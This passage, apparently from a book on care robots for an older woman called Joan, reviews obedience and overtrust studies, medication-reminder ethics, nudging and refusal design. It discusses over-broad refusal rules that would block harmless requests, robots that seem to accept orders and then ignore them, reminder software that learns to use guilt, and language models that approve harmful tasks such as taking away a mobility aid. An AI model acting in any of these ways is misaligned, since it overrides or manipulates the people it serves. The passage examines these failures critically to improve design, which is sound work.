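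Who is in the room seems to affect obedience in such studies. Dolinski, who also worked on the robot experiment, tested 40 people in each of four versions with a human experimenter. People obeyed more when the experimenter was in the room, and less when the person receiving the shocks was there. If this carries over to robots, Joan may find it harder to ignore a robot beside her chair than a message on her phone. The radar study found only weak support for this. People practised somewhat longer with a coach in the room than with one on a live video link, but the difference was clear only after the researchers allowed for how long each person had practised beforehand.

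### Following a robot through smoke

People in a fire want to get out, so those who follow a robot probably think it knows the way. Paul Robinette and four colleagues tested this trust in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), they recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. In some cases it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

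While the volunteer was reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in.

The institute reports that all of the volunteers followed the robot, however badly it had performed earlier, but Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that 26 of 28 followed it and the other two never left the room. That count excludes two more people whom the researchers removed from the study. In further trials, people began to doubt the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

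The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several explanations other than trust that the researchers considered. Participants may have guessed that they weren't in danger, wanted to be polite, or believed they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. These are serious possibilities, but they don't easily explain why people in earlier simulations, with no realistic emergency, stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes. The smoke and the alarm seem to have made a difference. The sign may have too, since some participants said they followed the robot because of it.

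*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) studied simulated evacuations in which the robot pointed one way and the crowd went another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions. That is useful if the robot is right, but if people can't check the explanation, it may make a mistaken robot more convincing without helping them decide whether to trust it.

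### When authority backfires

Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, found that a robot was less persuasive when it was presented as an authority, contrary to what the results above might suggest. Their 32 participants, aged 18 to 41, did difficult memory and attention tasks in which they gave an answer, heard a suggestion from the robot Pepper, and then gave a final answer. For half of the participants, Pepper ran the session with no researcher in sight. For the others, Saunderson ran it and introduced Pepper as a helper.

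Pepper was more persuasive as a helper than when it was in charge. Saunderson told Popular Science (*Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*) that the helper was about 60% persuasive with both men and women, while the robot in charge persuaded only about 25% of the men and 45% of the women. Sixteen people met the robot in each role, so the difference between men and women depends on a few participants. Pepper was also more persuasive when it offered money for right answers than when it threatened to take money away for wrong ones.

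In the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*, Saunderson's preferred explanation is that people don't accept a robot as a legitimate authority because they share no identity or history with it. Another possibility is reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be pressuring them and threatening their freedom to choose. In an experiment by Roubroeks, Ham and Midden, people reported more reactance to advice about saving energy when using a washing machine if a picture or film of a robot accompanied the text than if they read the text alone. So showing a robot with the advice may create resentment, even if the words stay the same.

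Ghazali and colleagues have also studied persuasion and reactance. In one task, people chose which of three charities should receive a euro, a robot argued for a different one, and the researchers recorded whether people switched. Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots* that the robot spoke from a script and a hidden person controlled it.

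Vonschallen and colleagues used a language model instead. Their Pepper robot talked with 12 people about a donation, a school timetable and a meal, and always argued for whatever each person had given the smallest share. Participants responded well to polite suggestions with reasons, but wanted arguments better suited to them. The study was too small to show how much the robot swayed anyone. Still, a robot that can answer objections and tailor its case may be harder to resist than the scripted robots in most of the earlier research.

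*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) calls the findings on robot authority mixed. It cites research in which people complied more with coercive language than with offers of a reward, which is hard to reconcile with Saunderson and Nejat's result.

### Why a right to refuse may go unused

The people renaming files had a clear right to leave, and just over half of those with the robot did. *Knowledge Isn't Power* concentrates on those who stayed, and argues that a robot can pressure people as another person would, while they make allowances for it as they would for a machine. Some participants said they obeyed because they believed the robot couldn't respond to anything new. They could have explained themselves to a person and left on good terms, but explaining would have been useless with the robot, so they had to obey it or walk out.

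Robots with language models can now respond to explanations, so this reason may now apply less. But knowing what a robot is doesn't always protect people from its influence. Popular Science describes an earlier study by Saunderson in which people were more likely to help a robot that said it would be happy or sad about their choice, even though they knew it had no such feelings.

*Knowledge Isn't Power* suggests that some users may be unable to make a meaningful decision about a robot, however well informed they are. The file experiment doesn't support so strong a claim, since so many people did leave. It does show that a manufacturer can't cite a sentence in the manual as proof that Joan is free to refuse.

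Automation bias, or over-reliance on machines, works differently, because the person may feel no pressure. It can lead to two kinds of mistake. If the robot fails to remind Joan about her blood pressure tablet, she may assume she has taken it. If it reminds her twice, she may take a second tablet despite faintly remembering the first, and become dizzy. A right to refuse doesn't help in either case, because it doesn't occur to her that there is anything to refuse.

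The closest recent evidence comes from chat assistants without bodies. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed five hard questions, on subjects such as physics and probability, with a language model. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong one with others. When people were shown the correct answer after each conversation, they learned whether to rely on the assistant, and followed the helpful one 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful assistant still persuaded people 48% of the time, and the helpful one did no better, at 38%.

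People also tended to rely on the assistant from the start, and relied on it less only when they saw that it was wrong. In another of the experiments, people followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

The questions were unusually hard. Students who answered them alone were right 47% of the time, about as often as by guessing between the two options, so participants had little knowledge to weigh against the assistant's. Joan knows far more about her own kitchen, but she may know as little about how her medicines interact as the students knew about physics.

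She will also get less feedback on the robot's warnings if she obeys them. If it tells her to get down and she does, she never finds out whether she would have fallen, so a needless warning looks the same as one that prevented a fall. She can learn that a warning was needless only by ignoring it, so a cautious person could follow a bad detector for years without seeing it make a mistake.

### What changes from one situation to another

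The results conflict less if we consider who seemed to be backing the robot. In Saunderson and Nejat's study, a human researcher had introduced the more persuasive robot, while the robot in charge had no visible backing. In the file and evacuation studies, too, people knew that a university had put the robot there. People may accept direction from a robot mainly when they accept the authority of the people using it, but none of these studies tested that directly.

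A field study suggests that some people will obey without such an introduction. In *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Agrawal and Williams stationed a robot as a guard at a building's exit, and about 60% of people did as it told them.

Urgency makes people readier to obey because it leaves no time to check, and a label such as "Emergency Guide Robot" gives them a reason not to try. Higher stakes don't consistently make people more or less obedient. People put up with tedium when they had only time to lose, but nearly all of them also gave what they thought were painful shocks. Designers therefore can't assume that Joan will start thinking for herself once something important is at stake.

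The table applies this to her home. The entries are judgements, since nobody has run these experiments in her kitchen.

| What the robot says | Why Joan might comply | Why she might not | Allowance to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fire. Leave by the back door." | She has no time to check | She can see that the back door is blocked | Judge the instruction almost as strictly as steering her by the arm |
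| "Your doctor wants you to take this tablet now." | The doctor's authority, and no way to feel whether the dose is right | She remembers taking it | Don't rely on her to catch a mistake |
| "Please get down from the chair." | Her daughter may hear about it | She can feel how steady the chair is, and has heard the warning many times | Expect refusals, and don't treat them as a fault to correct |
| "Shall we do your exercises?" | Politeness, or a visitor watching | She is bored, or feels bossed about | Don't take a yes today as agreement to a daily routine |

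The tablet instruction deserves the most care. On the ladder it is only advice, but it borrows a doctor's authority, and Joan gets no quick sign that it's wrong. An assessor should rate it well above a remark about the wobbly chair, even if the robot says both in the same mild voice. (How to word such advice is a matter for the design of reminders.)

### An hour in a laboratory and months at home

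Most of these experiments tested young adults in a single session. The cadets were about 19 on average, and the students in the first of Jones and colleagues' experiments were about 22. Boch and Thomas's *Human-robot dynamics* cites a review of surveys in which age made no significant difference to attitudes to robots, and people on average neither trusted nor distrusted them. These findings slightly support applying the results to Joan, but attitudes in a survey may not predict what people do when a robot is waiting for an answer.

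Nejat has also tested robots with older adults in care homes, hospitals and private homes. They usually complied with all the robot's requests and enjoyed the session, Nejat told Popular Science, but then said that the robot wasn't for them. Nejat thinks some people don't want to admit to needing help. The participants may also have complied because they wanted to cooperate with the visiting researchers. Anyone who measured only compliance would have concluded that the participants were happy to live with the robot.

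Counting how often people obey a robot also doesn't measure how obeying feels to them. Barlas (2019) studied this directly by looking at people's sense of agency when they chose an action freely and when a person or a robot told them what to do. A robot's log would show that Joan took her tablet at noon whether or not she found the reminder as intrusive as the man in New Hampshire found the one about his shoes.

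Over months of use, Joan could become more or less ready to obey the robot. She may get bored with its voice and stop noticing it. She will also see it drop things and bring the wrong jar, and may come to doubt it, though the evacuation study suggests that she might still follow it in an emergency. Or she may come to depend on it, stop keeping track of her tablets, and find it harder each month to tell when it has made a mistake. Joan would also have to refuse the same request day after day, whereas a participant who gives in to a robot in an experiment can go home afterwards.

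One way to find out whether Joan is following her own habits or obeying the robot is to turn off the optional advice for a week, with her agreement, and leave the tablet reminders on. If her days hardly change, the habits are probably her own. If she drops the exercises and is relieved, she had been obeying, but if she is annoyed with herself, she may want the robot to start asking again.

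## Designing reminders, advice and nudges

At noon Joan's robot reminds her to take her blood pressure tablet, and she answers "Later". By half past one, the robot hasn't seen her take it. She may have forgotten, she may be waiting for lunch, or she may have decided to skip it because yesterday's made her dizzy. She would probably welcome another reminder if she forgot, but if she has decided to skip the tablet, the reminder is an attempt to change her mind. The robot can't easily tell which it is, but it still has to choose between reminding her again and staying quiet.

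### A robot that weighs duties

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a Nao robot to deal with missed doses of medicine. It can find a patient, bring the medicine, give reminders and email an overseer, who would usually be a doctor. In their Scientific American article *Robot Be Good*, they explain that the robot balances three duties: helping the patient benefit from the medicine, preventing harm from a missed dose, and respecting the patient's autonomy. These are prima facie duties, meaning each one holds unless another outweighs it. The robot could violate the patient's autonomy by reminding too often or by emailing the overseer too soon.

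The doctor tells the robot when the patient should take the medicine, how much harm missing it could do, and how long that harm would take to reach its maximum. The doctor also enters the medicine's greatest expected benefit and how long the patient would take to lose it. As the hours pass, the robot recalculates how well each possible action would fulfil each duty. It reminds the patient when giving a reminder scores better than not giving one, and emails the overseer only if the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

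In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson imagine how such a robot would behave in an assisted living home. It reminds a resident to take a medicine that will make him more comfortable, but he is talking to someone and says he'll take it later. The robot accepts this. By the time it returns, a doctor has warned that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. The resident ignores the second reminder. The robot explains why it can't accept another delay, gets no answer, and tells a nurse.

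Their rule for telling the overseer uses a simple scale. An action scores from −1 to +1 on preventing harm, from −2 to +2 on benefit, and from −1 to +1 on autonomy, with negative numbers for violating a duty. For each duty, the robot takes the score for telling the overseer and subtracts the score for not telling. It then tells the overseer if any of these conditions holds:

- The difference for harm is at least 1.
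- The difference for benefit is at least 3.
- The differences are at least −1 for harm, −3 for benefit and −1 for autonomy.

Suppose Joan refuses a tablet that would only make her slightly more comfortable. Telling her doctor scores 0 on harm, 1 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, while keeping quiet scores 0, −1 and 1. The differences are 0, 2 and −2, which meet none of the conditions, so the robot accepts her refusal. The table compares this with two more important tablets.

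| What the tablet does | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes her slightly more comfortable | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − (−1) = 2 | −1 − 1 = −2 | Accept her refusal |
| Brings a large benefit | 0 − 0 = 0 | 2 − (−2) = 4 | −1 − 1 = −2 | Tell the doctor |
| Prevents some harm | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 | −1 − 1 = −2 | Tell the doctor |

The result can also change over time. Suppose the harm from a missed dose grows steadily to its maximum score of 1 over 24 hours, and telling the doctor would prevent it. After t hours, telling scores t/24 on harm and not telling scores −t/24, so the difference is t/12. When the difference reaches 1, after twelve hours, the robot emails Joan's doctor at midnight about the noon tablet. If the doctor had entered 12 hours instead of 24, the robot would send the email at six in the evening, so how long Joan's refusal stands can depend on a number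 she never sees.

### Who chose the cases and weights?

The Andersons used a learning program to derive the rule from cases in which ethicists agreed on the right action. The program searched for the most general rule that fitted every case. An early version learned from four cases and gave the agreed answer in the 14 other cases its scale allowed. Because the rule is explicit, the robot can report which condition led to its decision, and an assessor can trace that condition back to the cases behind it.

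In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) object that this makes the robot depend on ethicists' intuitions. They cite evidence that irrelevant details can sway moral intuitions, and that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. The evidence about ethicists is indirect, since it comes from research on whether they live up to their own beliefs. But Hooker and Kim are right that agreement among experts isn't an argument. The 14 correct answers show that the program learned the ethicists' pattern of judgement, but not whether patients would judge the same way.

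The Andersons reply that the robot doesn't need to settle all of ethics. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) think people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons wouldn't let the machine decide. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may have to act anyway. Joan's robot, for example, must either speak or keep quiet at half past one.

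The weights raise a separate problem. The Andersons left out the most serious violations of autonomy because they would never force a patient to take a medicine, and they counted trying again to change someone's mind as a minor violation. Joan might not think it minor if the robot emailed her doctor. She may care more about being able to skip a tablet privately than about the tablet's benefit, but she can't record this on the scale.

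Hooker and Kim quote an earlier version of the rule, under which health workers were to challenge a refusal only if it "isn't fully autonomous" and accepting it would cause harm or a severe loss of benefit. The version in Scientific American drops the condition about autonomy, so the robot challenges even a competent adult to prevent harm. This moves the rule from soft paternalism towards hard paternalism, though the robot uses only words and emails. Under the permissions suggested for Joan's household, her doctor would get tablet records only if she had agreed.

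Taken literally, the rule can recommend telling the overseer even when doing so is worse on every count, because differences of −1, −3 and −1 exactly meet its last condition. This may never happen with real medicines, but it is a reason to test a learned rule on unusual cases as well as the ones its designers had in mind.

Hooker and Kim would replace the scores with an account of the person's reasons. They treat an action as a conditional plan, such as "if no cars are coming, I'll cross". Pulling someone out of the way of a car she hasn't seen doesn't interfere with that plan, because she never planned to cross in front of one. Joan's plan might be "I'll take the tablet at lunch unless I feel dizzy". Telling her it's lunchtime helps her follow it. If she is dizzy and the robot keeps asking her to take the tablet until she gives in, it interferes with her plan, however mild each request is.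 This account fits the problem better than an autonomy score, but the robot has to know her plan, which it can learn most simply by asking her.

### Matching help to need

Joan also fills a weekly pill box, and the robot has to judge how much help to give. Wilson's Assist software has five levels of need. In "flow", the user is getting on well and the robot shouldn't interrupt. In "hesitation", something may have disrupted her, but she may not need help yet. In "confirmation", she is checking whether she has done something correctly. The last two levels are kinds of inquiry, in which she is either looking for information by herself or has realised that the robot is the best source.

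To judge the level, the software looks for two patterns in her gaze. If she looks up from the task at the robot while it isn't talking, she may want its attention. If she looks back and forth between the robot and something she has just done, she is probably checking her work. The software then plans the remaining steps of the task, taking her preferences into account, and bases its help on the next one. Wilson took the four levels of help from a manual for occupational therapists, who assess how well people can look after themselves.

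Here is one way to match the levels when Joan is filling her pill box:

| What Joan is doing | Level of need | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Putting tablets in steadily | Flow | Keeps quiet |
| Pausing over Wednesday | Hesitation | Waits |
| Looking from the box to the robot and back | Confirmation | Supportive words: "Yes, Tuesday's done." |
| Reading the label again | Inquiry by herself | A hint: "The label gives the number for each day." |
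| Asking "How many of these?" | Inquiry to the robot | A direct answer: "One in each day." If she is still unsure, it points to the compartment |

This makes the robot start with the least help that could work, so that it doesn't do everything for Joan. But a glance is weak evidence that she wants help. She might look at the robot because it moved, or because she wishes it would go away. A hint is also the wrong choice if she is about to put two tablets where one should go. The robot should tell her at once and let her check the label.

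The levels measure how much help someone needs with a task she is trying to do, so they don't solve the problem of the missed dose. If Joan has decided to skip the tablet, a more directive robot would be giving her help she doesn't need and hasn't asked for.

### Supportive and controlling help

Two robots could give Joan the same amount of help and leave her feeling quite different about it. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan offer an explanation in their self-determination theory, which holds that people's motivation depends on three needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness, or connection with others. Supportive help gives people reasons and choices and takes their feelings seriously. Controlling help pressures them with orders, guilt, threats or rewards, so they may do the task without accepting it as their own.

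Wilson applies this idea to robots. Too much help, or help that people have to follow blindly, can make them feel pressured into choices that they don't understand or that don't fit their goals, especially if they have to follow blindly when they suspect that the robot is wrong. An explanation may prevent this by connecting the advice to something the person wants, and it also gives her a chance to correct the robot. If the robot tells Joan that it is asking because the tablet has been in the dish since noon, she can reply that the tablet is yesterday's and that she has taken today's.

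Supportive wording does not prove that a robot respects Joan. The theory is about what motivates people, and a company could choose gentle words only because they get people to take more of their tablets. Wilson also acknowledges that designers still lack good measures of whether a robot supports its user's autonomy. An assessor therefore needs to check what happens after Joan refuses, as well as how politely the robot asks.

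### When a resident refuses

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied how people want a robot to handle a refusal. The robot would remind nursing home residents about therapy sessions and take them there. The participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews, they discussed each of the robot's tasks and picked the three most important values for that task from 14 cards. Some also took part in focus groups, and the residents' group saw a real robot demonstrate the interactions.

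Caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders wanted the robot to try to motivate a reluctant resident before accepting a refusal. One relative said of the robot, "It should motivate but not decide." Residents were more concerned with having a say in what the robot did for them, such as whether it should only remind them or also walk with them. But every group agreed that the resident should make the final decision.

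The groups differed over how hard to push residents. Therapists always try at least twice. One said the skill lies in noticing whether a resident is still deciding or has made up their mind, and doubted that a robot could do this. Two relatives wanted the robot to show some authority, politely, because residents might otherwise ignore it. Residents connected respect with having their decisions accepted.

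Therapists also wanted to be told when a resident refused, which Zhong and Schmiedel see as a compromise that keeps up her care without fully overriding her choice. Whether it does so depends on how the therapist responds. The report helps her if the therapist asks whether she is in pain. But if someone comes to persuade her every time she refuses, saying no to the robot only means that a person takes over the persuasion.

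Five residents from one nursing home can't represent older people in general. They were also discussing therapy, and skipping a session is usually less risky than skipping some medicines. The study recorded what people wanted from a robot but not how they reacted after months of reminders. Even so, it gives designers a reason to consult residents directly. A company that interviewed only staff and families would have heard that the robot should persist, and could have missed that the residents didn't ask for this.

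### Nudges that leave every option open

A robot can also steer Joan without asking her anything, for example by putting the tablet beside her teacup. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend such nudges as "libertarian paternalism". The approach is paternalist because it steers people towards what is good for them, and libertarian because it doesn't block their other choices or make them much harder. Borenstein and Arkin cite Thaler and Sunstein's example of cash machines that return the card before the money. Customers take the card almost without thinking, so fewer leave it behind.

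The case for nudging starts from people's limited attention. Thaler and Sunstein distinguish an Automatic System, which reacts quickly and instinctively, from a Reflective System, which reasons. Nobody can reason about every step on a staircase, so people leave much of daily life to the Automatic System, and the way a choice is presented affects what they do. Supporters of nudging argue that since every choice has to be presented in some way, it might as well be presented in a way that helps the person choosing.

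The argument that some arrangement is unavoidable works well for objects, since Joan's tablets have to be somewhere. It works less well for speech because the robot can stay silent, so a designer can't use it to defend a fifth reminder.

Thaler and Sunstein call their paternalism "soft" because its methods are mild, so a nudge needn't be soft in Feinberg's sense. If Joan has made an informed choice to skip the tablet and the robot keeps moving it next to her cup, the robot is working against her choice, even though its method is mild.

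Borenstein and Arkin describe two kinds of objection to nudges. One is that deliberately manipulating rational people fails to respect them, even when the motive is kind. The other is that people will misuse any technique that works, as marketers and political campaigners already do. Defenders can reply that people are forgetful and distracted and sometimes put themselves in danger, and that a nudge leaves them free to choose otherwise.

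The strength of this reply depends on how the nudge works. Some nudges prompt reflection. If the robot asks, "You planned to take this with lunch. Do you still want to?", Joan can think about it and say no. Putting the tablet by her teacup works partly by bypassing reflection, since she may swallow it out of habit. Bypassing reflection isn't always wrong. Few people would mind learning that cash machines return the card first so that they don't forget it. A fair test is whether Joan would be content to have the robot explain the nudge to her. If she would be annoyed, or if the nudge works only while she doesn't notice it, the designer should drop it or ask her first.

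### Nudging people towards justice and charity

Borenstein and Arkin discuss nudges meant to benefit other people, and take their example of an ethical aim from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit everyone, and the worst off in particular. A robot might smile when a child shares a toy and look disappointed when the child refuses. It might check an adult's diary and suggest volunteering for a literacy campaign in her free time, or encourage her to answer an emergency appeal. It might also tap a parent who is working, to draw attention to a child who has been watching television alone for a long time.

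They raise these possibilities for discussion and don't claim to have shown that such robots would be acceptable. They argue in the robots' favour that people can switch them off, which makes their influence easier to reverse than a biomedical attempt to improve someone's character. But designers would have to choose an ethical theory, and the main theories conflict. The parent might also take the tap as an accusation of neglect. Another worry is "moral paternalism", which tries to protect people from having a bad character and might amount to tampering with who they are.

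Suppose Joan's robot detects that her pension has arrived and suggests giving £20 to a flood appeal. Paternalism is usually defended on the grounds that it makes the person better off, but this money would help other people. The harm principle doesn't justify pressing her either, because she doesn't harm anyone by keeping her £20. She might still like the idea. If she has asked the robot to tell her about appeals from charities she chose, it is helping her live by her own values. If she hasn't, it is using its place in her home and its access to her bank balance to solicit donations she didn't ask to hear about.

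How the robot asks also matters. Borenstein and Arkin cite evidence that people are more likely to comply with a robot that shows emotion when it makes a request. They also mention Pleo, a robotic dinosaur that cries out as if in pain when someone knocks it over, and ask whether owners should be able to turn the cries off. If Joan's robot lowered its head as if sad when she declined to give, it would be using her sympathy for a machine to bypass her judgement and get money for somebody else. This behaviour should therefore be off unless she has knowingly turned it on.

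Health advice can also benefit people other than the user. If Joan takes her tablets, her daughter worries less, her doctor's figures improve, and the manufacturer can advertise the result. These benefits don't make the advice bad, but an assessor should ask whether the robot would still give it, as often and in the same words, if only Joan benefited.

### How personalisation becomes pressure

A robot that has been in Joan's home for a year can time its reminders much better than a new one. It may have learned that she never stops for anything during the one o'clock news but welcomes a reminder just afterwards. It may also have learned that she takes her tablet sooner when the robot mentions her daughter.

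*Responsible Personalisation* distinguishes this kind of learning from customisation, in which users choose settings themselves. In personalisation, the robot builds a lasting model of an individual user from what it infers about her, often without her direct input. Influence based on such a model can be acceptable if it serves the user's goals, is transparent, and lets her refuse. It becomes manipulation when it targets her thoughts or feelings mainly to benefit the system or its designers.

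A robot can learn to make people feel guilty without anyone intending it. Suppose its software tries several wordings of a reminder and keeps the ones after which Joan takes her tablet soonest. If "Your daughter will be worried" works best, the robot will use it more and more. The problem won't show up in the robot's records, because every tablet taken under pressure counts as a success. The paper makes the same point about autonomy in general, that behaviour which erodes it can look like success on measures of compliance or engagement.

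A robot's information about its user can also go out of date. If an infection leaves a woman confused for a week, her robot may start reminding her three times about every dose of medication. If she still waits for the third reminder after she recovers, the software may treat this as evidence that she needs all three. To test whether she does, the robot has to give fewer reminders from time to time, with her agreement.

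Emotional attachment adds to the pressure. According to the paper, people who are attached to a robot may comply with it more and become distressed when they lose it. It cites an older person in a care home who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal. Attachment can be a comfort, and Joan is entitled to be fond of her robot. But saying "I'll be sad if you don't" uses that fondness to persuade her without giving her a reason to take a tablet. She may find it harder to resist than an order, even if she knows the robot has no feelings.

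The paper recommends restricting emotional appeals and persuasive guidance unless the user or another key person explicitly allows them. For Joan, "another key person" is too broad, because her daughter could then approve using guilt on her. The paper also suggests that unnecessary reminders should need human approval before they start, and that users should be able to ask the robot why it did something and correct it.

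A designer can put most of this into practice by limiting what the robot may learn. It can learn when Joan likes to hear reminders, how loud they should be, and whether she prefers a voice or a light, but it shouldn't learn which feelings make her give in. It should also learn to wait when she has visitors, because if it reads a reminder aloud over lunch, her friends will hear about her blood pressure. If a language model writes the reminders, nobody has approved each sentence in advance, so, with her permission, someone should read a few weeks of them.

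### What to say about the missed dose

At half past one, the robot hasn't seen Joan take her tablet, but she could have taken it unobserved. If the robot tells her she missed her dose, she may believe it and take a second tablet, so the reminder should begin with a question. The wordings below run from supportive to controlling.

| What the robot says | How it works | Should it say this? |
|---|---|---|
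| "I haven't seen you take your noon tablet. Have you had it?" | Gives a fact and admits that the robot may have missed something | Yes |
| "Would you like it now, or shall I ask again after the news?" | Lets her choose the time | Yes |
| "Would you like to hear what your doctor said about skipping one?" | Offers a reason that she can decline | Yes, once |
| "Please take your tablet now." | Tells her what to do | Only if she likes reminders to be that direct |
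| "You've forgotten again." | Undermines her confidence, and may be false | No |
| "Your daughter will be upset." | Uses guilt | No |
| "I'll bring your lunch when you've taken it." | Makes help she relies on conditional | No. This is refusing help, whatever the tone |

The robot also needs a rule for when to stop. For an ordinary medicine and a user who can make the decision, this one would do:

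1. If she says no, the robot may offer the reason once, unless she has already heard it. It then drops the subject until the next dose.
2. If she says "later", it asks once more, at a time she chooses. If she puts it off again, it leaves the matter to her.
3. If she doesn't answer, it tries once more in case she didn't hear. If there is still no answer, it checks whether she is all right, which is a different question from whether she has taken her tablet.
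4. It raises the same dose again only if it has something new to tell her, such as a message from the pharmacist.
5. It tells someone else only under an arrangement she has agreed to, and lets her know when it does so.

This allows a second attempt, as the therapists wanted, but only if she hasn't yet given a clear answer. Some medicines need a stricter arrangement because missing one dose can be dangerous. Joan and her doctor should agree on that arrangement before the robot starts giving reminders, including how soon it alerts someone, which the Andersons' calculations could help them decide. If she refuses the blood pressure tablet several days running, she may be trying to tell someone about the dizziness, so the robot could ask whether she would like to speak to her doctor about it.

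## Building in refusal, override and shutdown

Joan's robot is bringing her tea when she sees that it has picked up yesterday's dirty cup, so she says "stop". She wants it to drop the errand but stay on, because she would still like some tea. If its only control is a power switch, she has to either accept the dirty cup or go without the robot's help.

A robot refuses when it declines an order, which limits what the user can do with it. The user overrides the robot by cancelling or reversing what it is doing, and shuts it down by switching the whole machine off. Overrides and shutdowns limit what the robot can do to the user, and a robot that refuses every dangerous order could still lack a stop button.

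### Checks before the robot obeys

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that should hold before a robot accepts an order. If Joan asks for a jar, the robot would check:

1. **Knowledge.** Does it know how to fetch a jar?
2. **Capacity.** Can its arm reach the shelf and lift the jar?
3. **Priority and timing.** Can it go now, or is it in the middle of something more urgent?
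4. **Role and obligation.** Does its role oblige it to take this order from this person?
5. **Permissibility.** Would fetching the jar break a rule, such as a rule against causing harm?

Separating the checks lets the robot explain which one failed. If it only said "Sorry, I can't", Joan wouldn't know whether the arm was broken or her daughter had banned herring.

Briggs and Scheutz built a simple version into a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and told it to walk forward while it was standing at an edge. Its sonar found no support ahead, so it refused and gave that reason. When the person repeated the order, it objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked. This was only a demonstration, and the researchers had written the robot's explanations by hand. But the refusal ended as soon as the person supplied a fact the robot lacked, which is how Joan would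 want a refusal to work.

The rule behind the demonstration would let a robot refuse too many of Joan's orders. The robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to pursue it and has no permission not to. It has that permission whenever the goal is unsafe, meaning that it could possibly harm any agent. "Any agent" includes the person giving the order, so the robot could refuse to bring Joan the herring because the salt might harm her. "Possibly" is also too broad, since a cup of tea can scald. A designer who borrows this rule needs to separate harm to the user from harm to others, and decide how likely harm must be before the robot may refuse.

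The check on roles can go wrong too. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, describe a contractor who asks for one more plank, and a robot that tears one off the neighbour's fence. In another example, a care home resident says she needs help in her room, and the robot follows her when it should have stayed in the common area. They count both as mistakes. The fence is an easy case, but the resident may really need help, and a robot that just refused would leave her without any. It would do better to tell her that it has to stay and call someone who can go. (Whose orders it should take depends on the permissions people have agreed.)

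### Harm to others and harm to the user

Suppose Joan quarrels with her visiting sister and tells the robot to take away her sister's walking frame. The robot should refuse. The refusal isn't paternalistic, because Joan has no right to give up her sister's freedom to move.

A robot should also refuse improper orders plainly. Briggs and colleagues cite evidence that a robot can influence people for the worse if it asks for clarification of an improper order, perhaps because the question suggests that the order might be acceptable. They also warn against a robot that appears to accept an order and then doesn't carry it out. This can deceive people, who may stop trusting the robot once they notice.

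Refusing for Joan's own good needs a different justification. *Granny and the robots* asks whether a robot should obey an older person who tells it to throw her off the balcony. Almost everyone would say no, but that doesn't mean the robot may refuse to fetch Joan's herring. In the balcony case, the robot would be doing the killing, nobody could reverse the result, and the order may come from an illness that affects her capacity to decide. The robot should refuse and get a person to her quickly. It should bring Joan the herring, because the harm is small and uncertain, she knows about the salt, and the robot is only carrying a jar.

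A robot should sometimes tell the user a relevant fact before acting on an order. If Joan asks for her blood pressure tablet and the robot saw her take one at noon, it should say so before fetching another. She may have forgotten, or she may reply that she dropped the first one down the sink, which the camera missed.

A robot's refusal puts pressure on the user even when she can override it. In an experiment that Briggs and colleagues describe, people told a Nao robot to knock down towers of drink cans. It protested when they chose the red tower, which they had seen it finish building, and showed signs of distress if they insisted. It complied after three repeated requests, but between a third and a half of the participants ended the task before that.

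Briggs and colleagues find this encouraging, because it suggests that people will listen to a robot that objects to something unethical. But the protest worked even though nobody would have been harmed if the cans had fallen. If Joan's robot looked unhappy whenever she asked for a jar of herring, she might stop asking. When an order affects only her, the robot should state any objection once, in a neutral voice, and then do as she says.

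### What language models agree to do

A designer may now leave these checks to the large language model that turns a spoken request into a plan for the robot. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested whether these models would refuse harmful tasks. They described a robot with arms, a voice and a phone, and asked each model whether particular tasks were acceptable and feasible. The 31 harmful tasks included theft, blackmail and taking away a person's mobility aid.

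All four models accepted the removal of the mobility aid. Lindahl (2025), summarising the research for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. Hundt and colleagues consider a system unsafe after a single such failure, just as engineers would ground a new aircraft if a critical part failed in its first few tests.

No robot moved in this study, and the models are now old. The prompts also named the objects to move rather than the kind of wrongdoing, which made the harm harder to recognise. But people at home would probably word such orders that way too. Joan's daughter might tell the robot to put the walking frame in the hall to get it out of the way. If Joan can't walk without it, the robot would be restraining her without touching her, even though the task would look like tidying.

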